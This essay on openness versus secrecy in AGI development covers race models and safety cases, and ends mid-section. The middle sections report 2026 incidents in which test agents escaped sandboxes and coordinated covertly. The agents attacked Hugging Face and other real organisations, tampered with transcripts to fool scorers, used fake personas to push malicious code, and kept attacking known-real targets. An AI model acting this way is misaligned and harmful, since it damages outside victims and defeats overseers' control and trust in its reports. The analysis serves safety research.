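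Kerckhoffs's principle is a good argument for publishing safeguards but a poor one for publishing AGI designs, because the two involve different adversaries. When the adversary is the AI system, developers should assume that it has learned how its monitors work, since models are trained on published text that may well include the papers on their own safeguards. Publishing a sound safeguard therefore adds little risk. But Yudkowsky was also worried about people who take a design and build the AGI themselves. A cipher's design is harmless, and its owner can change the key after a theft. Developers have no equivalent remedy once a careless group has a working AGI design.

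### A public cipher and an obscure one

In 1997 the American standards agency NIST invited cryptographers from any country to propose a new encryption standard. Fifteen designs qualified. Researchers published attacks on them for about two years, and the competing teams were among the keenest attackers. In 2000 NIST chose a cipher by two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, which is now the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). Its full design has always been public, and nobody has published a practical way to read messages by attacking the cipher itself.

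By contrast, hardly anyone outside the payment industry looked at the design of the processors that banks use to protect cash-machine PINs. The design wasn't strictly secret, since some manuals were online. Researchers published the first attacks in late 2000. Others soon found many more, and Anderson wrote that the technology had become largely ineffective. In February 2003 Citibank obtained an injunction against reporting flaws that he and two colleagues had disclosed as expert witnesses at a trial. They had rushed out a technical report in the days before the hearing, and it was downloaded more than 110,000 times.

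By Anderson's dates, the PIN processors had been in use for about fifteen years before anybody published an attack on them. This gives some support to secrecy, since Yudkowsky wants a lead of only a year or two. But the banks did not know about the flaws, so they did not use those years to fix them, and nobody can be sure that no thief found them first. Obscurity also lasts only until somebody has a reason to look. When Sky TV encrypted the channel that showed *Star Trek* in the early 1990s, students in Germany could no longer watch it legally, and they put considerable energy into breaking the encryption.

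### Why opening a system may help both sides equally

Two cases can't settle whether openness helps defenders more than attackers. Anderson argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that, under fairly ordinary assumptions, openness helps both equally.

He started from the known fact that testers of large programs find the obvious bugs first and then have to work longer and longer for each new one. After t hours of testing and repair, the chance of a failure in the next hour is roughly K/t, where K depends on how good the code was to begin with. If K is 1, a program needs about 10,000 hours of testing before it runs for 10,000 hours between failures.

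Now suppose that bugs are five times harder to find for people who can't see the code. (Anderson cites an estimate of three to five for mature software.) After 10,000 hours of testing, the average time an attacker needs to find a hole depends on who could see the code:

| Who sees the code | Hours an attacker needs |
|---|---|
| Testers and attackers | 10,000 |
| Neither | 10,000 |
| Testers only | 50,000 |
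| Attackers only | 2,000 |

If neither the testers nor the attacker can see the code, the testers' 10,000 hours achieve only what 2,000 would with the code visible, so they leave five times as many failures behind. The attacker is also five times slower at finding them, so the two effects cancel.

Software companies would like to be in the third row, where their own testers see the code and attackers don't. Anderson thought this advantage would soon disappear. Once a product has tens of thousands of users, those users do most of the testing, and they can't see the code either. Even if seeing the code made insiders 100 times more efficient, 30,000 outsiders would do as much testing as 300 insiders.

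A closed AGI project might keep the advantage for longer, because it could test its system heavily before letting anyone else use it. Against an attacker with no inside knowledge, opening the design helps only if outsiders multiply the total hours of testing by more than five. But a spy has inside knowledge, and so does an AI system that has learned how its own safeguards work. Hiding the design doesn't protect the project against them, so any extra testing is a gain. If publication brought in another 40,000 hours of outside testing, these attackers would need 50,000 hours to find a hole instead of 10,000.

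### Where the symmetry breaks

Anderson's result requires that there are enough bugs for statistics to work, that the bugs are independent, that people find them at random, and that somebody fixes each one immediately. He was clear that real systems depart from these conditions, and compared his theorem with one in economics which shows that, under ideal conditions, every well-behaved type of auction raises the same amount. In practice, small changes in the rules led some European governments to raise large sums from selling mobile-phone licences while others raised very little.

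Repairs are often slow. IBM used to fix mainframe bugs the eighth time somebody reported them. Anderson's group once gave a vendor nine months to fix a flaw before publishing it, and the vendor spent that time arguing about which department was to blame. If repairs take this long, publishing a flaw mostly helps attackers at first, but the threat of publication may be the only thing that gets it fixed.

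A system with very many rare bugs also favours attackers. Anderson imagined a system with a million bugs, each showing up about once in a billion hours of testing. An attacker needs to find only one, which takes about 1,000 hours. A defender who tests for a million hours finds about 1,000 bugs, so the chance that the defender has already fixed the one the attacker found is about 0.1%. Opening the system does little to change the attacker's advantage.

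Other departures seem to favour openness. Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users as Linux, so the formula predicts that it should have been 10 to 20 times more reliable. Both had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year. Anderson inferred that Linux was making up the difference through better code or testing, perhaps because programmers take more care when others will read their work. The comparison is rough, though, because people may have been more eager to attack Windows.

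An AGI would break several of the assumptions. Its failures might not be independent, because a single mistake in training could give the system a wrong goal that shows up in thousands of situations. This could favour openness, since an outsider who found that mistake would explain many failures. Repairs are also less certain than in ordinary software, because retraining a model to stop one kind of bad behaviour may leave the cause in place. A developer that has released the model for download also can't recall the copies.

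The theorem also describes the long run, in which systems fail, somebody repairs them and the failure rate slowly drops. If the first serious failure of an AGI is fatal, nobody will be able to make repairs afterwards. Developers could then use K/t only to estimate how much testing they need beforehand. To expect a million hours without a disaster, they would need about a million hours of tests in which the same failure could have occurred harmlessly.

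The attackers in Anderson's model break into a system that someone else built. His theorem does not cover a rival who reads the published design and builds their own system, and Yudkowsky wanted secrecy mainly because of such rivals.

### Bostrom's separate verdicts

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom, then director of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that openness takes several forms, which people wrongly treat as one. A laboratory can publish its code and keep its plans secret, for example, or the reverse.

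In the near term, he considered almost any kind of openness desirable because existing techniques would reach more people at little cost, though he made an exception for things like the code of autonomous weapons. He was less sure about the somewhat longer term. If a law or social norm forced everyone to be open, companies might invest less in research because competitors could copy the results for free. A single laboratory that chose to be more open would probably speed up progress, although he cited an economic model in which even free research slows growth by driving out private inventors.

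Bostrom's long-term concerns were whether developers could control very advanced AI and whether the people who had it would use it for the common good. Openness might bring advanced AI sooner and leave less time to prepare, but he expected a little more openness to change the speed only modestly. He gave more weight to openness narrowing the gap between competitors. With several others close behind, a developer may lose its lead if it stops for six months to finish a control method, or if its safe version runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. This is Yudkowsky's argument from lead time, although Bostrom presented it as one consideration among several.

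Bostrom thought outsiders might contribute more to safety than to performance. Developers can fool themselves more easily about their AI's safety than about its capability, because they get much more objective feedback on capability. Outsiders can correct that bias. They may also be more willing than a company to work on safety, which benefits everyone but earns little profit for whoever does it. He added that the argument could reverse for an exceptionally altruistic and careful group, because outsiders would dilute its focus. In a footnote, he noted that most groups will believe they fit this description whether or not they do.

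Bostrom was also unsure whether spreading power through openness would be good. Elon Musk had defended OpenAI's openness by saying that if everyone has AI, no small set of people can dominate the rest. Bostrom agreed that openness makes a monopoly less likely, but he thought it also made worldwide coordination harder, which would be dangerous if some future technology were much better for attack than for defence. Secrecy can also increase a powerful group's advantage. In a simple model of his, a project needs several key ideas and each researcher finds them independently. If a lone researcher has a 10% chance of finding any given idea, ten researchers who share their results have about a 65% chance. When a project needs five ideas and everyone works in secret, the team of ten is about 11,700 times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher. If four of the ideas are public, the team is only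 6.5 times as likely to succeed.

His long-run verdicts on the different kinds of openness were:

| What a developer reveals | Long-run verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | Probably harmful near the end of a race, less so early on | Narrows the leader's margin for caution |
| Safety techniques and risks | Good, if little else leaks with them | Other developers can use them, and outsiders can improve them |
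| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed | Helps society prepare but may intensify the race |
| Goals, values and governance | Generally good | Builds trust and favours projects with widely shared aims |

If advanced AI is far away, any science or code that researchers publish today will have spread by the final stage, so a project could start open and close later. Bostrom saw a problem with this plan, because one reason for openness is to promise that everyone will share in the benefits of AI, and that promise isn't worth much if the project can withdraw it at the critical moment.

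Secrecy may also make a project worse at its own work. Notes on hazardous information from Nonlinear, a charity incubator, summarise an essay which argues that secretive organisations slowly decay. Outside experts can't point out mistakes, so colleagues settle technical disputes by pleasing the right people, and nobody has to justify waste. An open organisation that suddenly closes keeps its good habits for a while, so the essay recommends secrecy only as a rare, short-term measure. Corey Wood, who compiled the notes, complained that the essay had no examples, and asked why private companies that hide their product development don't fail in this way. Another commenter suggested that the need to make a profit prevents this decay. If so, decay would be a problem for Yudkowsky's ideal project, which would be closed and committed to the common good, with no customers to tell it when it was getting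 worse.

### Racing to the precipice

Bostrom's doubts about revealing capabilities came from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the paper's model, several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so a team can make up for lower capability by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

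A team scores 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if anybody causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team scores 1 − e, where e measures enmity and ranges from 0, when the teams don't mind who wins, to 1, when they consider losing as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the equilibrium, in which no team would do better by changing its own level of caution.

Suppose two teams have full enmity and μ = 2, so that ability matters more than cutting corners. If neither team knows any team's capability, including its own, both choose full safety. A team that cut its safety from 1 to 0.9 would raise its chance of winning by about 5 percentage points, but it would also have a 10% chance of disaster in the half of cases where it wins. The gain and the loss are equal, so the team has no reason to cut safety.

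Suppose instead that each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then gamble by taking few precautions, since the equilibrium safety level is half the team's capability. A team with a capability of 1 takes only half the possible precautions. If everybody's capability is public, the stronger team always wins, but its safety level equals its lead. With a lead of 0.3, it would risk losing if it set its safety level above 0.3, because its rival would rather drop all precautions than lose.

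The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% |

Surprisingly, disaster becomes more likely as you read down each column. Going from two teams to five also raises the risk by at least 25 percentage points in every row. Bostrom expected openness about code and science to produce more teams near the front.

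With less enmity between teams, public information can be safer than private information. If enmity (e) is 0.5 and μ is 1, two teams have about a 56% chance of disaster when each knows only its own capability, and about 42% when both capabilities are public. The risk is still lowest when neither team knows any capabilities, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues also warned that secrecy could make it harder for teams to build the trust they would need to agree to slow down.

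The model leaves out most of what a supporter of openness cares about. In it, every team already knows how much risk it is taking, so outsiders can't teach it anything about safety. The information teams receive is about how capable their rivals are, and learning this doesn't make them any better at building AI. The model is therefore evidence about announcing capabilities rather than publishing research. It does support Yudkowsky on one point, because when capabilities are public, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows.

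### Later models

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between states to adopt a dangerous military technology. It finds that revealing rivals' capabilities can either lower or raise the risk. States compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but have more reason to cut corners if they learn that they are close. So it is too simple to conclude from the 2013 model that less information is safer. The paper also finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely.

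Openness can also change the gap between the leader and a laggard. In the model of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is behind will sometimes hold off using a risky technology until it catches up, if the two states are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable. Published research that helped such a laggard catch up could remove its reason to wait. But sharing can also restrain a laggard. In *The IAEA Solution*, the leader gives the laggard some of its discoveries, and in exchange the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology. Both keep the bargain because it is in their interest, though when the rewards of winning are high, this works only for some sizes of gap. The leader needs enough private knowledge to have something to offer, so a policy of publishing everything would make the deal impossible.

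Today's AI companies see one another's released products but often not one another's internal systems. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes this in its model of a race by assuming that others see a firm's internal progress only after a delay. In the 2013 model's terms, this case falls somewhere between private and public information. The 2026 model also assumes that internal systems create risk only once the firm deploys them, which would be wrong for an AGI that could do harm from inside the laboratory.

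### Publishing safety work and withholding the rest

If different kinds of openness have different effects, a developer can try to choose among them. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) asked which aspects of AI research should be open and which closed. She noted that many people were justifiably afraid of leaving the power to create AGI and decide its values to a few. The usual selective policy is to publish work that makes AI safer and withhold work that makes it more powerful.

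The argument for publishing safety work is strongest if you don't know who will build AGI first. Suppose ten laboratories are equally likely to do so, each would have a 20% chance of causing a disaster if it did, and one of them discovers a method that halves the risk. If it keeps the method private, the overall risk drops only to 19%. If it publishes and everyone adopts the method, the risk drops to 10%, and if half of them do, to 15%. Publishing is worthwhile unless it raises the risk by more than it lowers it, for example by making the race closer. A closed project that was almost certain to come first would have much less reason to publish. Yudkowsky was trying to describe such a project, but he didn't think one existed.

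Unfortunately, safety work and capabilities work are often the same work. The best-known example is training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. Christiano and others developed the method to get AI systems to do what people want, and it later made ChatGPT much more useful to customers. Bostrom allows for this overlap when he calls openness about safety techniques unambiguously good only if it doesn't "spill over too much" into other kinds of openness. He also thought safety work was likely to be relatively open anyway, so a general push for openness would help it less than it would help other AI research.

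Supporters of the selective view can reply that research doesn't have to divide cleanly into alignment and capabilities, as long as they can tell which one an idea helps more. Suppose alignment is ten years away and AGI is eight, so AGI arrives two years too early. An idea that saves a year on both leaves the gap as it was. An idea that saves three years on alignment and one on AGI closes the gap, so people should publish it even though it brings AGI closer. Soares would answer that nobody can estimate those numbers in advance for the kind of research MIRI was doing. That is a serious objection to publishing new theories of how minds work, but a much weaker one to publishing a paper which shows that a popular monitoring method fails, because developers learn from it what to worry about but get little help in building anything.

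A developer can also publish part of a piece of work and withhold the rest. Nonlinear's notes list options between publishing everything and saying nothing, such as releasing part of a result or showing it only to certain people. They suggest considering how much effect the information could have and how soon others would find it anyway. If others already know it, secrecy is pointless and people should try to control how it gets used. Computer security researchers customarily wait until a flaw has been fixed before publicising it. An AI laboratory could do the same by describing how its model deceived a monitor, warning other laboratories that use the monitor, and leaving out the training recipe that made the model so capable.

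Developers still make these choices about their own work. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on models that anyone can download, found large differences in safety practices between developers and no common standard for deciding when to release an advanced model openly. It proposes tiers of release that depend on rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety rather than on ideology or commercial pressure. Research would need a similar system, because a company that decides alone can withhold its most valuable methods by calling them dangerous and publish its most flattering results as safety work.

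## Whether AI systems press on their safeguards as an attacker would

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each reported that AI agents they were testing had attacked real companies or tried to deceive real people. (An agent is a model that works through a task step by step, with tools such as a command line.) Pope had disagreed with Yudkowsky's side about whether a trained system would search for holes in its safeguards, and these cases are some of the first detailed public evidence on that question.

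If Yudkowsky is right, a capable system with a goal will reach states its designers never considered, and when they block one route it will look for another. If Shah was right in 2018, such cases will be few and will appear first in systems too weak to do much damage, so developers can catch and repair them. Both views allow for some failures, so counting failures won't do much to show which is right. It is more useful to ask whether the failures came from the system searching for routes to its goal, and whether the repairs held.

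### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a platform where people share AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skill with ExploitGym, in which each agent gets a piece of software with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a secret string, called the flag. The agents ran in separate containers (sealed-off software environments) with no direct connection to the internet. They fetched any extra software they needed from a package repository that OpenAI ran internally. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking because it wanted to measure what the models could do.

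Two staff members of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the incident. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found that they could leave one another messages in the package repository, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI wrote in its technical report on the incident that the agents got into parts of Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

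The trouble began when agents got stuck on tasks they couldn't solve and looked for another way to get a passing score. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs don't allow the intended attack. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, and submitting it would have been enough. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts to see how they got the flag. So hundreds of agents spent days trying to defeat a check that, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI puts more weight on their search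 for the solutions themselves.

The agents worked as an organised attacker would. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments to others. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help the rest. Over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board joined the attack, although they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. At least one refused, calling the activity malicious in its reasoning. A reader quoted that reasoning in a comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the LessWrong copy of METR's report, and asked for the agent's name so that people could honour it.

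### Two months of warnings

According to OpenAI's chronology, the first signs appeared in training. On 8 May an agent working on a spreadsheet task needed files it could not access, and it tried and failed to reach the internet through the package repository. On 12 May another agent left a note in the repository asking for a missing file. By 26 May agents had reached the internet through the repository, and an internal team had seen some of this activity around the same time.

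A month later, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the repository. A monitoring alert on 27 June led staff to the improvised message board, and the on-call team advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' traffic brought the repository down. OpenAI then took it offline, rebuilt it and blocked the routes the agents had used.

The tests resumed on 7 July with the repair in place. Just after midnight on 8 July an agent was on the public internet again, and later that day agents had built a new message board from a different feature of the repository. They had found another previously unknown flaw.

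The attack on Hugging Face peaked on 11 July. OpenAI did not know about it at the time, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that some of them could have prompted an earlier response.

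Shah was therefore right about the order of events. Small failures of the same kind as the big one came first and did little damage. But his argument also depends on somebody acting on them. In June OpenAI's staff knew that the agents had a message board nobody had intended, so the isolation was already not working as designed. Coral would have stopped the run then, without asking whether the board was dangerous, just as she treats a crash as proof that she no longer understands the code.

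The failed repair is better evidence for Yudkowsky because the agents responded to it by looking for another weakness, which a bridge strengthened against the wind would not do. Cahalan's distinction between accidents and arranged failures groups these agents with attackers, even though they were only optimizing for a better score.

### What training had rewarded

OpenAI reviewed past training runs to find out where this behaviour came from. One agent was supposed to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it found a weakness in the set-up, copied the original and earned the reward. Another had to make a social-media post show a particular time, but its interface couldn't set the time. It took full control of the machine, changed the time and also earned the reward. Such probing became more common during one of the training runs for the model that led the attack.

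Pope was right that the training procedure is not an adversary. But it rewarded models for finding holes, and the models kept looking for them in places where nobody had meant to train them to look. Training supplied the optimization pressure without an enemy that Coral describes, and the trained models then searched on their own. The July agents met the condition under which Pope accepted that a security mindset is appropriate.

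Shah treats a small failure as information for the developers, but his argument doesn't allow for the model learning from it too. Unlike an ordinary bug, a model in training can get better at exploiting a failure that is left unfixed. OpenAI reports that the agents that set up the second message board had trained while the first one and the route to the internet were open. The model therefore learned from the early failures as well, and seems to have done so faster than the company did.

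### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude reached the internet and broke into the systems of a total of three organisations. The prompts described Claude's environment as a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that ran the tests with it.

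Three different models were involved, and they reacted differently when they came across signs that their targets were real:

- Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, and it carried on each time.
- Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package on a public registry, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. It had considered early on that this would be wrong if the internet were real. It then talked itself out of the idea, partly because the date on the systems was 2026, which it took as proof that somebody had staged them.
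- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one. It later worked out that the target was real, and stopped.

Anthropic considers these incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software around the model. That seems fair for the first mistake, since none of the models had to break out of anything. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which kept attacking a company after realising that the company was real. Anthropic also wrote that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have, whatever it believed. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), by contrast, OpenAI called its own agents' actions misaligned with their assigned tasks.

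Coral's complaint about seven keys on one disk applies to Anthropic's tests, where a single mistake defeated both of the safeguards that were supposed to protect outsiders. The machines were meant to be offline, and Claude's safety training had taught it not to attack real companies. But the prompt told Claude that everything it could reach was fictional. When the machines turned out to be online, that statement became false, and it gave Claude a reason to ignore its training.

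### AISI's open connection

AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, and gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the conditions a human attacker would have. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It created several fake people online and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless, but the maintainer still refused the code.

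One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for using the accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used them. AISI's agents behaved like OpenAI's in this respect.

However, none of the agents tried to break out of the isolated machines they ran on or to attack AISI's own systems, as an attacker presumably would have. They may have had less reason to, because they already had internet access. AISI does not rely on agents holding back in future. It wrote that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries", a view similar to Yudkowsky's in 2017.

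### The assumptions that failed

Each incident depended on at least one belief that turned out to be false:

| Tester | What people assumed | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An agent with no direct connection cannot reach the internet | It could get there through a shared service |
| OpenAI | Agents in separate containers work alone | They left each other messages and divided up the work |
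| OpenAI | The rebuilt repository was safe enough to restart the tests | It had another unknown flaw |
| Anthropic | The test machines were offline | They were online |
| AISI | Agents would use the internet only to fetch tools | Some used it to target real people |

Ordinary paranoia would have been enough in several of these incidents. Anyone who considered that the connection might be open could have tested it before the first run, and Anthropic lists this check among the measures that might have prevented its incidents. A shared service that untrusted code can reach is also a standard concern. OpenAI's engineers could not have known the particular flaws in the repository, but they could have asked what would happen if it had one. These incidents fit rather well with John_Maxwell's view that most organisations lack even ordinary paranoia.

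AISI had already imagined the risk, so more imagination would not have helped much. It accepted the open connection as reasonable for earlier, weaker models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. AISI needed a rule requiring it to review the decision with each new model, or a design that depended less on that decision.

The second row is the hardest for ordinary paranoia, because an engineer would have had to imagine test subjects that found each other through folder names, gave each other work and sacrificed their own scores for the group. Someone with the full security mindset would have seen the weakness without imagining any of this. They would have noticed that the isolation relied on the claim that nothing one agent writes can reach another, and that a repository all the agents could write to made the claim doubtful.

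### How rare is rare

Most runs in all three cases showed no such behavior, which is good evidence that current models don't attack every system they encounter. Anthropic's six runs were about 1 in 23,500. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than 6% used the message board and no more than 3.5% attacked Hugging Face.

These rates depend heavily on opportunity, though. More than nine in ten of the OpenAI agents that had been on the board for some hours before the attack took part in it. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to end up on the board if their task was harder and if they had longer to work on it. AISI's figures also vary between models. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, and the other five models in none of their combined 44. A low average over many short, easy tasks is therefore a poor guide to what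 a persistent model will do with a task it cannot solve. Developers are trying to build persistent models because customers want them.

Human error also contributed to every case. OpenAI and AISI both set tasks that some agents could not solve as intended, or believed they could not, and all three organisations had switched off safeguards that their public products have. OpenAI says that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure can drop more than 100-fold when the same kind of test uses the set-up and instructions of its public products. If this result holds up, ordinary measures help a lot, but it is preliminary and comes from the company's own experiments, in which the agents had not spent months finding ways around those instructions.

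One reason for optimism is that people found all these cases, published them and changed their practice, but it is hard to say how many they missed. The known cases are the ones that set off an alarm, annoyed a victim or left a transcript that somebody later read. AISI's alarm went off only three days after the behaviour began, but nobody noticed Anthropic's earliest incident, from April, until Anthropic went looking in late July. The two victims it could reach had not noticed either. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of further incidents across all the major AI companies.

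The changes in practice make the iterative engineers look more like Coral. Besides the pauses that followed, OpenAI now designs its research systems expecting that an attacker may compromise any single machine or service, and it puts independent controls around each. Its monitors read the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign, and they are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within another 30 that the alarm was false. OpenAI believes that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. AISI used to allow internet access by default and now wants a reason for each grant. These developers learned from failure, as Shah said they would, and much of what they learned was to stop relying on assumptions.

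### Safety cases

Developers also need to do this before the failure, which is harder. DeepMind's researchers want them to write safety cases for that purpose. Feakins, Habli and Morgan explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that a safety case is an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most advanced AI should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and it counts training as development. That wider scope is useful because OpenAI's agents began leaving notes during training, long before anyone would have argued about deploying them.

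For OpenAI's test environment, the core of such a case might have been four claims:

1. An agent can reach its own container and the package repository, and nothing else.
2. The repository supplies software packages and offers no route to the internet.
3. Nothing that one agent writes can reach another.
4. If any of these claims turns out to be false, somebody stops the runs.

The third claim had failed by 13 May, when agents began to find each other's notes. The first two had failed by 26 May. The fourth failed on 27 June, when staff learned of the message board and let the test go on. To restart on 7 July with a valid safety case, OpenAI would have had to write down why the third claim was true again. By its own account, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board at that time.

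With these claims, people know in advance which observations should worry them, so somebody on call at the weekend doesn't have to decide from scratch whether a strange message board is a problem. Making the claims required no foresight about Hugging Face.

A safety case is less strict than Coral's safety-story in two ways. It aims at "acceptably safe", so it can include risks that people have weighed and accepted, as AISI did with its open connection. It is also tied to a context, which changes whenever the model does. AISI's judgment was sound for one generation of models but wrong for another. A developer would have to reopen the case for every new model, and probably during training as the model improves. Coral's safety-story stays valid longer where it can remove its dependence on the model's capability, but nobody knows how to do that for some safeguards.

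Developers can also present hopes as claims in a safety case. OpenAI's technical report explains how agents got out of a test environment, yet one of its section headings is "Cybersecurity evaluations like ExploitGym were conducted in a secure environment". Coral would reject that claim, along with "the login system works to keep out attackers", because a reader can't tell what evidence would count against either one.

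### Systems their overseers cannot follow

The 2026 agents did not hide very well. They wrote their plans plainly in their chain of thought, where OpenAI could read them afterwards. METR found that at least 20% of the agents in its dataset considered tampering with their transcripts and that about 7% did so at least once, by making the record show a false result for a command. All the examples it found were small tests. The agents meant to fool the automatic scorer, and METR saw no sign that they were thinking of human readers. They also did not tamper with their reasoning, which one supposed nobody was recording.

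OpenAI says that none of the tampering attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see, but METR found altered results in the transcripts that OpenAI gave it. They may be referring to different runs or different logs, but a developer that intends to rely on its logs should want to know which.

These cases are not evidence of a hidden wish for power. The agents were trying to pass a test, and the attack died down when most of them suddenly stopped running on 12 July. It is encouraging that the Anthropic model that stopped on its own was the newest of the three, but three isolated incidents don't support much of a conclusion, as Anthropic itself warns. AISI could not establish when its agents knew that they were dealing with real people.

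The record is least informative about the systems that worry Yudkowsky most, those more capable than the people and programs that monitor them, because it would not include an attack that such a system concealed well. OpenAI's new monitoring depends on models continuing to write down what they are doing, and future models will probably learn from published text that includes these reports. One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the incident was a major warning shot and might be the last one we get.

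The agents had produced far more text than METR's three investigators could read, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The copies wrote well over a thousand pages. They sometimes sided with the agent whose transcript they were reading, and one failed to make clear that an agent's plainly malicious act was malicious. The investigators did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

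## What secure engineering and secrecy cost in time

There is no direct test of Coral's minimum delay (50% or two years, whichever is less), because nobody has built the same AI system both carefully and carelessly and timed each. But one group of software engineers kept good records of how much time care added, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each paused parts of their work and published how long the pauses lasted. The best evidence on secrecy still comes from the Second World War.

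### What it took to prove a kernel correct

seL4 is the kernel of an operating system, the part with full control of the hardware, so a single bug in it can damage everything else on the machine. Researchers at the Australian institute NICTA and the University of New South Wales wrote it and then proved, with a computer checking each step, that the code does what its specification requires. It is a small program. By the count of Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, seL4 has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, and the proof covers 7,500 of the C lines. The proof itself takes up 200,000 lines.

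*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) explains that the team described the kernel three times. The first description specifies what each operation should do, the second adds how the kernel does it, and the third is the C code. The team then proved that each later version behaves only in ways the previous one allows. Many security properties are much easier to prove about the first description, and once proved there, they also hold for the C code.

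The proof still depends on assumptions, such as that the hardware works and the start-up code is correct. Klein and colleagues list them, which is roughly what Coral wants from a safety-story. The proof also doesn't help if the specification describes the wrong behavior.

The work took this many person-years:

| Task | First time | Repeat, as the team estimated it |
|---|---|---|
| Design and code | 2.2 | about 2 |
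| Specifications and proof | 11.5 | 6 |
| General tools for proving things about programs | 9 | already built |
| Total | 22.7 | 8 |

How much extra work the verified kernel's 8 person-years represents depends on the comparison. A standard formula for estimating software effort gives 4 person-years for an ordinary kernel of this size, or half as much. A team in Karlsruhe spent about 6 person-years on a kernel called Pistachio, so by that measure the verified kernel takes about a third more work. seL4 itself took 2.2 person-years before anyone began the proofs, and the verified kernel takes 3.6 times that.

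The last comparison is the fairest test of Coral's claim, because she assumes both teams have the same tools and insights. The seL4 team wrote its prototype in Haskell, a programming language it could translate automatically into the proof software. This saved so much effort that Klein and colleagues recommend the method even to people who don't plan to prove anything. A careless team could use the method and skip the proof, which is the sort of copying Coral had in mind.

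Coral was talking about calendar time, so the person-years need converting. If four people could divide the work perfectly, they would need a little under seven months for the kernel alone and two years for the kernel with its proof. The proof would therefore add about 17 months, whereas Coral's minimum for a seven-month project is three and a half. This supports her claim, but a proof is far more than she asks of most software. OpenBSD's developers review their code without proving it, and that kind of care should take less time.

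Before the main check of the C code started, student projects and an attempt to move the kernel to another type of processor had uncovered 16 defects in the code. The extra work of the proof uncovered another 144. Most were typos, misreadings of the specification or places that somebody had forgotten to update, so ordinary testing can miss even easy mistakes.

For a buyer who needs that much assurance, the proof was cheap. The kernel and its proof together cost $362 per line of code, and the team expected a repeat to cost $127 per line. The industry's rule of thumb was $1,000 per line for a high grade of security certification, which demands less than a full proof.

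### Changing a system after the proof

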